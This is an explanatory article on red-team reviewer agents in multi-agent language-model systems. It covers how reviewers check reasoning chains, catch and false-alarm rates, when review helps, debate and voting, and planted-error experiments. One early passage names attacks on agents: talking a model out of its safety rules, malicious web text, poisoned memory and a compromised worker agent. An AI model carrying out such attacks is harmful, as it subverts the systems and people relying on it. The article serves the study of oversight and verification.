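# Red-team review of reasoning in multi-agent LLM systems: what it catches and what it misses

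## How a red-team agent reviews reasoning before synthesis

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, adding it to the text so far, and repeating this until the answer is complete. An agent is a model plus the software around it, called a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) writes this as agent = model + harness. The harness controls what text the model receives at each step (its context). It also runs the tools the model calls, such as a web search or a piece of code, and adds the results to the context. A multi-agent system consists of several language-model instances that have separate roles or contexts and pass work to one another. The instances can all be copies of one model.

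An agent that works on a hard question usually writes out its steps, which form a reasoning chain. When several agents have worked on a question, one agent has to merge their results into the final answer, a stage called synthesis. A false figure in one chain enters the merged answer looking like the true figures around it. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem inside a single agent's work, where one plausible but false intermediate claim can contaminate everything that follows.

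Designers add a red-team agent, or reviewer, to stop such errors before the merge. They instruct it to find flaws in another agent's reasoning, not to improve or continue it. In the simplest arrangement, one model plays every part. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) has a model write a thesis, then an antithesis, then a synthesis that takes both as input and gives the final answer. The steps are largely independent, so the antithesis can respond to a thesis that a person wrote.

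An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A city wants to know what it would save each year by replacing 12,000 street lamps. One agent looks up the lamp inventory, another works out the energy, a third finds the price of electricity, and a fourth writes the answer. Each new lamp draws 100 watts less than the old one, the lamps burn 4,000 hours a year, and the city pays $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The chain has three lines:

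- 12,000 lamps × 100 W = 1,200 kW
- 1,200 kW × 4,000 hours = 4,800,000 kWh, or 4.8 GWh
- 4,800,000 kWh × $0.15 = $720,000 a year

The reviewer attacks this chain before the fourth agent turns it into a recommendation to the city council.

### Two neighbouring practices

A red-team agent that reviews reasoning is part of the finished system. It runs on every question and looks for unintended errors. In AI, "red teaming" usually refers to a different practice, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as systematic adversarial evaluation to find failure modes before deployment. The attacks the guide lists for agents include attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, malicious text in a web page that the agent will read, and false entries in the agent's long-term memory. It also lists a compromised worker agent that sends malicious messages to the agent in charge. A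 reasoning reviewer might notice those messages, but nothing in its design guarantees that.

Debate is closer to red-team review. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, traces it to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in which agents argue against each other before a human judge, on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In most recent versions, every agent first answers the question, then criticises the others' answers, then revises its own in response. The criticism and revision repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and some designs add a judge at the end to pick the winner.

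If each agent criticises all the others, *n* agents and *r* rounds take *n* + *rn*² prompts per question. The agents first write *n* opening answers, and each round then adds *n*(*n* − 1) critiques and *n* revisions. Four agents and two rounds take 36 prompts. A single reviewer that reads each of four reasoning chains once needs four prompts.

A bigger difference than cost is that a debater starts with its own answer, while a red-team agent does not. In the street lamp example, one debater might defend $720,000 and another $600,000, and they would argue over which figure to keep. A red-team agent only has to show where the reasoning behind $720,000 fails. Pecher discusses a failure of the debate format in which an agent abandons a correct answer to agree with the majority. A lone reviewer has no majority to join, but it can still withdraw a good objection if the design lets the author reply.

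### What the reviewer receives, does and reports

The reviewer needs at least the reasoning chain and the original question. Without the question, it can check whether the chain is consistent, but not whether it answers the question. Zhang and colleagues, whose system solves olympiad problems, give their reviewer the problem, a frozen copy of the candidate solution, the acceptance criteria and a short summary of the current round. They withhold the hidden reasoning and conversation history of the agent that wrote the solution. The reviewer also cannot edit the solution, which prevents it from silently fixing errors.

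Other designs hand over much more. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system for long mathematical proofs in which agents called "falsers" attack each candidate.

The falser receives the problem, the proposed strategy, a shared directory of earlier results, the output of any program run to test the strategy, and earlier falsers' objections.

Next, the reviewer gets its instructions. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) prints the whole prompt for a reviewer that checks solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The reviewer must only find and report issues, not correct errors or fill gaps. Similarly, the falser in the Google system must attack the strategy without rewriting, polishing or defending it, except to name the smallest weakening that would save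 it. Its prompt also lists likely weak points to attack, such as hidden assumptions, boundary cases, inequalities that point the wrong way, and programs that do not test the claim they are supposed to test. A prompt for the street lamps would list units, sources, the lamp count and the burning hours as points to check.

A usable finding identifies the location, nature and severity of a fault. Huang and Yang require the reviewer to quote the faulty passage, briefly describe the problem and label it a "critical error" or a "justification gap". A critical error breaks the logic of the proof, so the reviewer skips the steps that depend on it but still checks any independent parts. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. In that case, the reviewer assumes the conclusion holds and continues.

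Suppose the lamp chain contains the line "1,200 kW × 4,000 hours = 480,000 kWh". The reviewer would quote the line, give the correct product of 4,800,000 kWh and label the mistake a "critical error", because it makes the saving ten times too small. The tariff does not depend on that product, so the reviewer would still have to check it. If the reviewer stopped at the first error, the author could correct the product and resubmit the chain with a wrong tariff. Lin and colleagues also ask the reviewer to suggest, where possible, an easy test that would settle the objection. For the burning hours, that could be checking last year's meter reading.

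The system then has to act on the finding. The author can revise the chain, or the system can drop the claim, keep it with lower confidence, or send it to an external check. An external check is a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running code, using a formal proof checker or taking a measurement.

In the Google system, each candidate goes into synthesis with its objections attached. Most stages start with 16 candidates. Eight merging agents each draw five of them at random, with their objections, and write a new candidate. Further layers reduce these eight to five and then to one. The merging agent must address every serious objection, either by dropping, narrowing or fixing the attacked claim or by showing mathematically why the objection is wrong. An objection that it can neither resolve nor rebut goes into the new candidate as an open point. The city's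 answer would then read "$720,000, if the lamps really burn 4,000 hours a year".

The argument for external checks is that many defects are invisible to the process that created them. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a loop of four stages: execute the action, observe the result through a different code path, compare it with the original intent, and correct any discrepancy. The second stage is the most important because it can reveal these defects. For example, when a spreadsheet formula evaluates differently from the way it reads, the problem is visible in the computed cell but not in the formula itself.

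A report that lists no defects should be read with caution. Lin and colleagues point out that a clean record may only reflect weak tests and does not establish correctness.

### Five flaws in one estimate

The street-lamp estimate can go wrong in at least five ways, and a reviewer has to do quite different things to catch them. Each row below changes only one thing in the chain.

| Flaw | What the draft contains | Effect on the answer | What exposes it |
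|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation | 1,200 kW × 4,000 hours = 480,000 kWh | $72,000 instead of $720,000 | Redoing the multiplication |
| Wrong tariff | $0.25 per kWh, a household price, instead of the city's $0.15 | $1,200,000 instead of $720,000 | The city's electricity contract |
| Inconsistent lamp counts | 12,000 lamps in the inventory, 10,000 in the energy calculation | $600,000 instead of $720,000 | Reading both steps together |
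| Omitted installation cost | $720,000 presented as the net gain, with no mention of $3.6 million for installation | $720,000 instead of $480,000, if the cost is spread over 15 years | Comparing the answer with the council's question |
| Shared false assumption | 4,000 burning hours in every agent's work, although the city switches the lamps off late at night and the true figure is 2,500 | $720,000 instead of $450,000 | A meter reading or switching log |

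The calculation slip is the only flaw here that is visible on a single line. When the tariff is wrong, the arithmetic is still correct, and a reviewer that has only the text can only ask where the $0.25 comes from. It is probably less likely to ask when the number looks normal, as $0.25 does.

A reviewer can easily catch the inconsistent lamp counts if it sees both steps, but it can't catch them if it sees only one. The omission is hard to report in a format that requires quoting the faulty passage, because the fault lies in what the draft leaves out. Whether the omission is a flaw also depends on what the council asked. If it asked only for the saving on the electricity bill, $720,000 is right.

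The false assumption about burning hours is the hardest to catch. Every agent used 4,000 hours, so their agreement looks like confirmation, and a reviewer that makes the same assumption will pass it too. Lin and colleagues give one reason not to settle proofs by a vote over final answers, which is that agreement among candidates can hide a shared error. Errors are correlated when two models share them more often than chance would produce. Further review is unlikely to catch these errors if every reviewer starts from the same wrong belief about when the lamps are on.

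Any of these flaws could be a planted error, meaning one that an experimenter inserts on purpose to know in advance where the mistake is. Errors that agents make unprompted are harder to study because someone first has to establish that they are errors.

### Catch rate, false alarm and false acceptance

Suppose a draft contains all five flaws and the reviewer files four findings: the calculation slip, the inconsistent counts, the missing installation cost, and a complaint that 12,000 × 100 W does not make 1,200 kW. The last is a false alarm, meaning that the reviewer flagged something correct. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, here three out of five, or 60%. Precision is the share of findings that are real errors, here three out of four, or 75%.

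Many systems need only a verdict on the whole draft, so the counting changes. Suppose the agents produce 20 separate estimates, of which 12 contain an error and 8 are sound:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 flawed estimates | 9 | 3 |
| 8 sound estimates | 1 | 7 |

The catch rate is now 9 out of 12, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 out of 8, or 12.5%. The three flawed estimates that passed review are false acceptances. They make up 25% of the flawed estimates but 30% of the accepted ones, so a reader of any study has to check which figure it gives. The other 7 of the 10 accepted estimates are correct, so the precision of the acceptances is 70%.

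Scoring by verdict can also make a reviewer look better than it is. If the reviewer rejects the estimate with the false burning hours only because it misread the kilowatts, the rejection appears in the table as a catch, although the reviewer never noticed the real error. An author who acts on that report will change the correct kilowatt figure and leave the false hours as they are.

Published papers use "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently. Liu uses "verifier false positives" for false claims that a checker accepts, which are false acceptances. Zhang and colleagues list "false positives and false acceptances", so by "false positives" they must mean false alarms. Huang and Yang use "false negative" for a reported error that is not an error, which is also a false alarm.

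The catch rate and the false alarm rate have to be read together, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, or avoid all false alarms by passing everything. Liu's *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, a checking system whose goal is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions rejected below a small fixed limit.

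### Whole answers or single steps

A reviewer can judge a finished answer as a whole or each step separately, and Liu describes a system of each kind. In Rethlas, a theorem-proving system with two agents, the reviewer receives a whole draft proof and accepts it only if it finds no critical errors and no gaps. In Danus, a larger successor, a reviewer judges each claim separately. An accepted claim enters a graph of facts, with links to the facts it depends on. If a fact later turns out to be wrong, withdrawing it also removes every fact that depends on it.

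*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) takes the division further. Every sentence with mathematical content must appear word for word in at least one step, and the checker gives each step one of three labels. A step is "verified" only if every item it uses is confirmed, "flawed" only if the flaw is explicitly demonstrated, and "open" otherwise. The "open" label would be useful in the street-lamp example, because the checker could apply it to a tariff without a source instead of having to call the tariff right or wrong.

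Step-by-step review gives the reviewer less to read at once, but it can miss flaws that involve more than one step. Lin and colleagues therefore add a reviewer that reads the whole assembled proof. Each section may look sound on its own even though one uses another's result under the wrong assumptions, a case is missing, or the conclusion does not match the original target. The inconsistent lamp counts and the omitted installation cost are errors of this type.

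### Full history or bare claim

In same-conversation review, a model checks its work in the conversation that produced it. In fresh-context review, the reviewer, which may well be the same model, sees the work but not that conversation. Liu sums up the usual advice as "continuous author, fresh referee". The author keeps its history so that it can refer back to partial progress and dead ends, while the referee sees only the draft and its references so that the author's train of thought does not distract it. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the separation reduces anchoring, the pull of a conclusion one has already seen argued for.

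In the extreme version, the reviewing agent receives only a claim, without the argument for it. Lin and colleagues mention an earlier system, Momus, that extracts the key conjectures from a stalled proof and has fresh agents try to prove each conjecture and its negation. In the city example, a fresh agent would receive "the lamps burn 4,000 hours a year" and look for evidence for and against it.

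A reviewer that starts fresh does not see the energy agent's history, so it would miss any sign there that the agent came across the late-night switching schedule and ignored it. Starting fresh also adds work because each new agent has no memory of earlier ones, so the prompt must supply the full context, as *Adversarial Review* (2026), a procedure for checking computer code, warns. When a reviewer replies to its critic, the procedure recommends continuing the old conversation where possible.

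### "Improve this" or "refute this"

A reviewer asked to refute a draft lists objections that somebody can check, whereas one asked to improve it writes a new draft, often without recording what was wrong with the old one. However, asking for a refutation also pushes the reviewer to find objections, which makes false alarms more likely.

OSVerify addresses this by splitting the review between two agents. The first aims for coverage and proposes possible errors, naming a claim or step each time and explaining why it may invalidate the solution. The second receives the problem, the solution and a single proposed error, and decides whether that error is real and substantial. The design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. In the street lamp example, the proposer could question all the inputs because the validator would reject the objection about kilowatts. Some bug-finding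 pipelines extend the idea into a series of stages, in which a finding advances only if attempts to refute it fail.

*DIAGPaper* (2026), a system that looks for weaknesses in scientific papers, filters the reported weaknesses using an agent that plays the paper's author and contests each one over several rounds. It counts a weakness as valid if the paper's own text supports the criticism with specific evidence, and does not try to establish whether the paper's scientific claims are true. Such a filter should be good at removing criticisms that misread the text. It looks less suited to an objection like the one about the tariff, where the evidence is in a contract outside the text.

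### One reviewer or several

Additional reviewers can be separate agents or repeated runs of one agent. Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes all five runs of the same reviewer. Repeated runs help when the reviewer misses an error on one run and catches it on a later one. Huang and Yang report from experience that the reviewer seldom misses critical errors, but they did not measure how often it does.

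The system needs a rule for combining the reviewers' reports. Under a majority vote, four reviewers that carelessly pass a proof outvote the one that found the switching schedule. In the Google system, a single concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, whatever the other reviewers concluded. This keeps a correct objection from being outvoted, but it also lets one mistaken objection block a sound proof, so the rule works well only if someone checks whether the defect is real.

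### Same model or a different one

Huang and Yang use one model as both author and reviewer. They suggest mixing models as a next step, because one model may catch a subtle error that another misses. Review is same-family when the author and reviewer are related models from one developer's line, and cross-family when they come from different lines. Same-family review raises the concern that related models may miss the same errors.

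In *Critic-Guided Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reasoning for Reliable Mathematical Problem Solving*, Sharif and Rehman (2026) built a small system to compare different validators, with and without written critiques. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, solves 1,319 school-level word problems. A validator then returns one flag for the reasoning and one for the final answer. In half of the set-ups, the validator also writes a critique, which the solver sees before trying again. The validator is either the same model as the solver, a larger Llama model, or one of two OpenAI gpt-oss models.

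Reported accuracy was 73% to 80% without critiques and 85% to 94% with them, but these numbers are hard to trust. In the runs without critiques, the same solver answered each problem once under the same settings, so changing the validator should have barely affected its accuracy. Yet reported accuracy varied by more than seven points, which is too much for chance on 1,319 problems. The validator's own verdict probably determined the score, so a lenient validator made the solver look better. The runs with critiques also gave the solver extra attempts. The system clearly illustrates the loop, but its results provide little evidence about which model is the better reviewer.

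### Who may overrule the reviewer

Published systems differ in which agent has the final say on a red-team objection. That choice matters because an agent that can overrule objections may dismiss correct ones, but mistaken objections do damage when no agent can overrule them.

In *MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent called the Skeptic raises questions about a draft, each with a type and a priority. A Responder defends the draft, and a Researcher checks the disputed claims. A Judge then decides whether to accept the draft, send it back for revision or order a new plan. All the roles run on one underlying model, and the Researcher relies only on that model's internal knowledge. Claims that pass the Researcher's check go into a store that is kept even when the Judge orders a new plan, so "4,000 burning hours" would remain there if it had once been accepted as a verified fact.

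In Danus, only the reviewer can decide whether a claim is true, and software permissions enforce this. Worker agents can submit claims but not judge them, and the agent that manages the project can do neither. Permissions are stronger than a written instruction to respect the reviewer, because a model can ignore an instruction but cannot use a tool it does not have. *Adversarial Review* relies on instructions instead. It lists excuses that should send an agent back into the review loop, including that the agent sides with the reviewer even though the critic disagreed.

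Zhang and colleagues divide the authority to accept work between a reviewer and a formal verifier. The author agent must address every finding and cannot accept its own work. For mathematical tasks, it must also write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a small trusted program check every step mechanically. The verifier confirms that the proof establishes the exact statement set in advance, uses only permitted assumptions, and is valid at every step. A candidate needs approval from both, so the reviewer cannot approve a proof that the verifier has rejected.

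The verifier takes the formal statement as given, so the reviewer has to check that it matches the original problem. If it doesn't, even a correct proof solves the wrong problem. How often the reviewer misses such errors is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully characterised its false alarms and false acceptances. In the street lamp example, a calculator can confirm that 1,200 × 4,000 × 0.15 is 720,000, but it can't detect that the 4,000 is wrong if the lamps go dark at midnight. The reviewer still has to check where that figure came from, and a meter reading should take precedence over any agent's conclusion.

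## What probability theory says about when review helps

A reviewer leads to some wrong chains being repaired and some correct ones being spoilt, and review only pays if the repairs outnumber the damage. Suppose a share *p* of chains is wrong. The reviewer catches a share *r* of these, and the author repairs a caught error with probability *c*, so *p·r·c* of all chains go from wrong to right. The reviewer also flags a share *f* of the correct chains by mistake. An author who acts on such a false alarm spoils the chain with probability *d*, so (1 − *p*)*·f·d* of all chains go from right to wrong. The net gain in accuracy is:

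gain = *p·r·c* − (1 − *p*)*·f·d*

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong chains (*r* = 0.6) and 20% of correct ones (*f* = 0.2), and the author repairs half of the flagged wrong chains (*c* = 0.5) and spoils a quarter of the flagged correct ones (*d* = 0.25). If 30 of 100 chains are wrong, the reviewer catches 18 and the author repairs 9. The reviewer also flags 14 of the 70 correct chains, and the author spoils 3.5 of them on average. Review therefore adds 5.5 correct answers. If only 10 chains are wrong, the author repairs 3 and spoils 4.5, so review loses 1.5 correct answers. The gain is zero when the share of wrong chains, *p*, equals *f·d* / (*r·c* + *f·d*), which here is 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%.

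So the same reviewer can help a weak author and harm a strong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect. A model that is usually right gives the reviewer many correct answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix, so even a small harm rate (*f·d*) can cancel the gains from a much larger recovery rate (*r·c*).

The harm can be substantial in practice. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) had models revise their own answers. The share of all answers that went from right to wrong was at most 2.1% on one benchmark but reached 13.25% on two harder ones. Revision still raised accuracy on every benchmark when results were pooled across models, so it must have corrected more answers than it made wrong.

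The formula also shows why it can help to check a reviewer's findings before the author acts on them, as OSVerify does with its second agent. Suppose this agent removes three quarters of the false alarms and a tenth of the real catches. Then *f* falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and *r* from 0.6 to 0.54. With 10 of 100 chains wrong, the loss of 1.5 answers becomes a gain of about 1.6.

### Repeated rounds and long chains

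If these rates stay the same from round to round, repeated review moves accuracy towards a bound of *r·c* / (*r·c* + *f·d*). In the example this is 86%, the accuracy at which one round breaks even. An author who starts at 70% rises to 75.5% after one round and 79.1% after two, while one who starts at 90% falls to 88.5% and then 87.5%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also concludes that accuracy converges to a bound when models revise their own answers, and that it falls if it starts above the bound. More rounds therefore can't make up for a reviewer whose bound is too low.

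Long chains raise the false-alarm rate, *f*. Suppose a reviewer checks every step separately and wrongly flags 2% of correct steps. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a correct 40-step chain is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With *f* = 0.55, the gain of 5.5 answers in the first example becomes a loss of about 0.7. To keep *f* at 0.2 over 40 steps, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about 0.56% of correct steps.

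Two things reduce this problem. False alarms may cluster, for instance when a reviewer misreads a symbol and objects to every line that uses it, so fewer chains contain a false alarm. Longer chains are also wrong more often, which gives the reviewer more errors to catch. Still, a small per-step error rate for the reviewer can be far too high for a long proof.

### When a rejected answer leads to a new attempt

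Some systems don't repair a rejected answer but ask the solver for another one. For this case, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the precision of the accepted answers (the share that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy. The reviewer accepts 1 − *f* of the correct answers and 1 − *r* of the wrong ones, so:

verifier gain = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *r*)] − (1 − *p*)

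Suppose the solver is right 70% of the time and the reviewer accepts 95% of correct answers. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are correct and the reviewer accepts 665 of them. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.6, it also accepts 180 of the 300 wrong answers. Precision is then 665 / 845, or 79%, a gain of 0.09 over the solver's 70%. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.3, it accepts 90 wrong answers, precision rises to 88% and the gain doubles to 0.18.

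By contrast, accepting every correct answer while leaving the false-acceptance rate at 0.6 would add less than 0.01. A false alarm does little harm here because it only leads to another attempt. Verifier gain is positive whenever the reviewer is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, a much easier condition to meet than the break-even point for repairs.

However, the formula assumes unlimited attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact result for *N* attempts when the system submits a random accepted answer, or nothing if the reviewer rejects them all. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the precision times 1 − (1 − *s*)*ᴺ*, where *s* is the share of all answers that the reviewer accepts. In the example with a false-acceptance rate of 0.6, *s* is 0.845. One attempt gives a 66.5% chance, which is worse than having no reviewer, and two attempts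 give 77%.

Iyengar found the same effect in an agent that fixes software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering the fixes through a language-model reviewer lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The reviewer rejected correct fixes, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

A less obvious problem is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong. The calculated gain from a reviewer with a false-acceptance rate of 0.3 is still 0.18. But resampling doesn't correct any answers, because the solver never gets the hard questions right and the reviewer eventually accepts a wrong answer to each. The reviewer could help only by leaving those questions unanswered.

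Real solvers lie in between. In Iyengar's data, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the results of actual resampling for 144 pairings of solver and reviewer, allowing up to ten attempts. The two were correlated, more strongly at ten attempts than at three. This is good evidence that verifier gain ranks pairings sensibly, but a correlation doesn't show that it accurately predicts the size of the improvement.

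### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers that each catch half the errors will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, because both miss an error only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. If the second reviewer instead finds four fifths of what the first one found, the overlap is 40% of all errors, so together they catch 50% + 50% − 40% = 60%. The second reviewer catches half of all errors when tested alone, but it finds only a fifth of the errors the first one missed.

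Whether a second reviewer is worth adding also depends on its false alarms. The table uses the earlier values of *c* and *d*, on the assumption that 30 of 100 chains are wrong and that the author acts on an objection from either reviewer.

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct chains flagged | Net gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Two, independent in everything | 75% | 36% | 4.95 |
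| Two that catch mostly the same errors but raise independent false alarms | 60% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Two that overlap by four fifths in both | 60% | 24% | 4.8 |

In the third row, the second reviewer makes the system worse because it catches few new errors and adds a full set of new false alarms. In the fourth row, the system does nearly as well as it would with fully independent reviewers, because the false alarms overlap too. So knowing that two reviewers are correlated is not enough to decide whether to use both.

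A majority vote among reviewers has a similar problem. If most reviewers would accept the same wrong answer, voting makes its acceptance more certain. Iyengar proves that, for a given question and with unlimited attempts, voting lowers the precision of accepted answers exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

He tested this with eight language-model judges, comparing one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%. The share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls were mostly wasted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised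 the share of problems solved by up to 4.8 points.

Assuming independence can also mislead a system about which reviewers to trust. Without an answer key, a program can estimate each reviewer's reliability from how often the reviewers agree, but only if they agree because they are right and not because they share mistakes. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that weights reviewers this way and assumes independence. The method did worse than a simple unweighted combination in 7 of 10 settings.

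### The precedent in software

Engineers faced the same question decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority output. If the programs fail independently, even three mediocre ones can make a reliable system. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

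Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

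Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), that calculation gives 127 joint failures. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected value. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

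The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these faults.

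About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One suggested explanation is that compilers and tests may remove the one-off mistakes, so the mistakes that survive are disproportionately ones that different people make. Something similar could happen with reasoning chains. If an author model checks its own work before submitting it, the errors left for the reviewer may be the ones a similar model is least likely to notice.

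The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that multiple versions can be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless.

A recent replication supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. There were 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of 224 programming problems and found that voting achieved less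 than half the improvement that independence would allow.

Review differs somewhat from a vote among programs because a reviewer sees the author's argument. The reviewer may spot a missing case that it would have missed if it had written the solution itself.

### Why debate among like agents may add nothing

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model a debate in which agents see only one another's answers and treat each one as a vote. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. It picks an answer at random, with probability equal to its belief in that answer. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included.

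Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. Adding the five answers to each agent's weights gives expected weights of 6 and 4, so the expected belief is still 0.6. If all five happen to be right, the belief rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. Debate can change the agents' beliefs, but on average it doesn't move them towards the truth. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

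Voting does help in this model. A majority of the five agents is right 68% of the time before the debate and 67% after one round. It drops because chance results in the first round now affect all the agents.

The experiments fit this reasonably well. Average accuracy per agent stayed roughly flat across debate rounds. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, voting without debate averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best form of debate, but all of that lead came from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of the best debate format tied with voting or did slightly better.

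The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. Identical agents that all hear one another meet this condition, but a reviewer with new information breaks it. Replacing one of the five agents with one that has read the street-lamp meter and believes the correct answer with probability 0.95 raises the average belief to 0.67 and the other four agents' expected belief from 0.60 to 0.635.

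That is a disappointing rise for an agent that has seen the meter. Under the same rule, the informed agent also counts the others' votes, so its expected belief falls from 0.95 to 0.81, and the average over all five stays at 0.67. Better information raises the group's average only if the group also stops counting every answer as one vote, for example by letting a meter reading override four guesses. Choi and colleagues show how large the gain could be by using an artificial rule under which an agent never changes a correct answer. After five rounds, accuracy on a logic benchmark was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. No real system can use that rule because it requires knowing the correct answer, but a sound objection or an external check can achieve part of the same effect.

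A reviewer may help without outside information. The theorem treats another copy of the model as one more draw from the same beliefs, but checking a claim can use a different ability from producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could state it unprompted. This favours asking a fresh copy "do the lamps burn 4,000 hours a year?" over asking it to redo the estimate. But when Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but often confirmed both versions. A model that had learned an old lamp schedule and then a new one might accept either.

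### The rates are not fixed

These calculations treat the reviewer's rates as fixed, but the rates depend on whose work is being reviewed. Iyengar used a fixed set of tests to check programs written by 17 models. The tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Stronger models' errors may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. If so, *p*, *r* and *c* all fall as the author improves, and the case for review weakens faster than the base-rate effect alone implies.

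The rates also vary by question, so averages can mislead. Iyengar used average judge accuracy to predict that nine judge calls would produce a gain of 10 points on GPQA, but the actual gain was 4.8. The prediction based on each question's own rates was 4.6.

The net-gain formula also weights every wrong chain equally. A slip that turns $720,000 into $72,000 counts as one wrong answer, the same as a rounding error, although the city council would care much more about the slip. The council also receives a single answer merged from the chains. If that answer is right only when four independent chains are all right, raising each chain's accuracy from 70% to 75.5% lifts the chance of a correct answer from 24% to 32%. But if all four chains use the same false figure of 4,000 burning hours, the merged answer may still be wrong after three of them are repaired.

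## Experiments with planted errors: which kinds of flaw are found

The calculations above assumed a catch rate for the reviewer. To measure it, experimenters usually plant errors in a text that seems sound and count how many the reviewer reports. Because they know the type of each error, they can also compare catch rates across types. Testing the reviewer on an unaltered copy shows how often it objects when no errors have been planted.

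The method has two weak points. First, the edit may not create a real error if it only deletes a line that any reader can supply. In the street lamp estimate, removing the installation cost changes the answer, but removing "1 kW = 1,000 W" does not. Second, someone has to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes the planted error or something else nearby. Most experimenters leave that to another language model or a simple matching program, and check only a sample by hand.

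### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on the same flawed reasoning chains. They had an OpenAI model write step-by-step moral judgements of 400 social scenarios, each an image with a short description. After checking these chains for existing errors, they altered one sentence in some of them. An omission removes a sentence that the verdict depends on and smooths the transition between the sentences around it. A contradiction rewrites a sentence so that it conflicts with an earlier one. A hallucination adds a plausible detail that appears in neither the image nor the text.

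Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether its reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69% of chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with a hallucination and 39% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the clean chains.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models all had trouble catching omissions. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of contradictions, 50% to 88% of hallucinations and only 30% to 68% of omissions. The catch rate for omissions depends heavily on the prompt, but Park and colleagues contradict themselves about which prompt produced these figures.

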